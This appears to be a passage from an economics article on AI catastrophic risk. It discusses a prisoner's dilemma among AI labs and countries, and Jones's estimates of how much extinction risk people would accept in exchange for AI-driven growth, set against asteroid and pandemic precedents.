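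Getting AI developers to hold back is harder, because a single developer who continues can cause the catastrophe that the others gave up income to avoid. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals. Chevalier expects the same problem between countries. If the United States limited its AI development, other countries might speed up theirs to take the profits, especially poorer ones, where extra income matters more.

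Deflecting an asteroid doesn't require giving up a fortune, but avoiding the risk from AI could mean giving up an enormous amount of income. In slides from August 2025, Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Someone who values each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, but about 25% if the AI also halved death rates from disease.

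Asteroid budgets contain no example of a government giving up that kind of benefit. The pandemic is a closer precedent, but as Chevalier points out, the people who stayed at home were mainly protecting themselves.
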